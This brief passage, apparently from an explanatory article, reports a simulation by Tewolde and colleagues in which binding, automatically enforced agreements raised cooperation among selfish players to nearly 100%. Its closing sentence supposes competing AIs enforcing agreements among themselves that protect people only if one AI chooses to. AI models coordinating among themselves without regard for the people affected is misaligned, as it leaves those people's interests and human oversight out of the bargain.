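When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation under the first three rules rose to nearly 100%. Selfish players can therefore learn to restrain themselves if agreements are binding. In the experiment, software made every payment automatically. Competing AIs would have to build an equally reliable way to enforce their agreements, and those agreements would protect people only if at least one AI had a reason to include that protection.
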